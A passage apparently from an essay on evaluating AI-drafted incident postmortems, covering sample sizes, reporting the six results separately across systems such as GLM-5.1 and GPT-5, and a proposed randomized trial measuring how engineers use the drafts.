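One incident can't establish any of this, because a model may answer differently when asked again. Even with 100 different pairs, a measured pass rate near 50% would be uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The incidents should also come from several systems, since GLM-5.1 led the eleven models on the shop's faults but fell well behind GPT-5 on the ticket service's. Evaluators should report the six results separately, because an average would let a good score on expired certificates make up for blaming people without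 evidence, and a company might care much more about one than the other.

The pairs measure the quality of the draft, not what an engineer does with it. To test that, a company could plant a fault in a practice system and randomly give each engineer a draft from either a model that did well on the pairs or one that did badly. It would then record how many engineers found the fault, how long they took, and how many reran the missing query before undoing the release.
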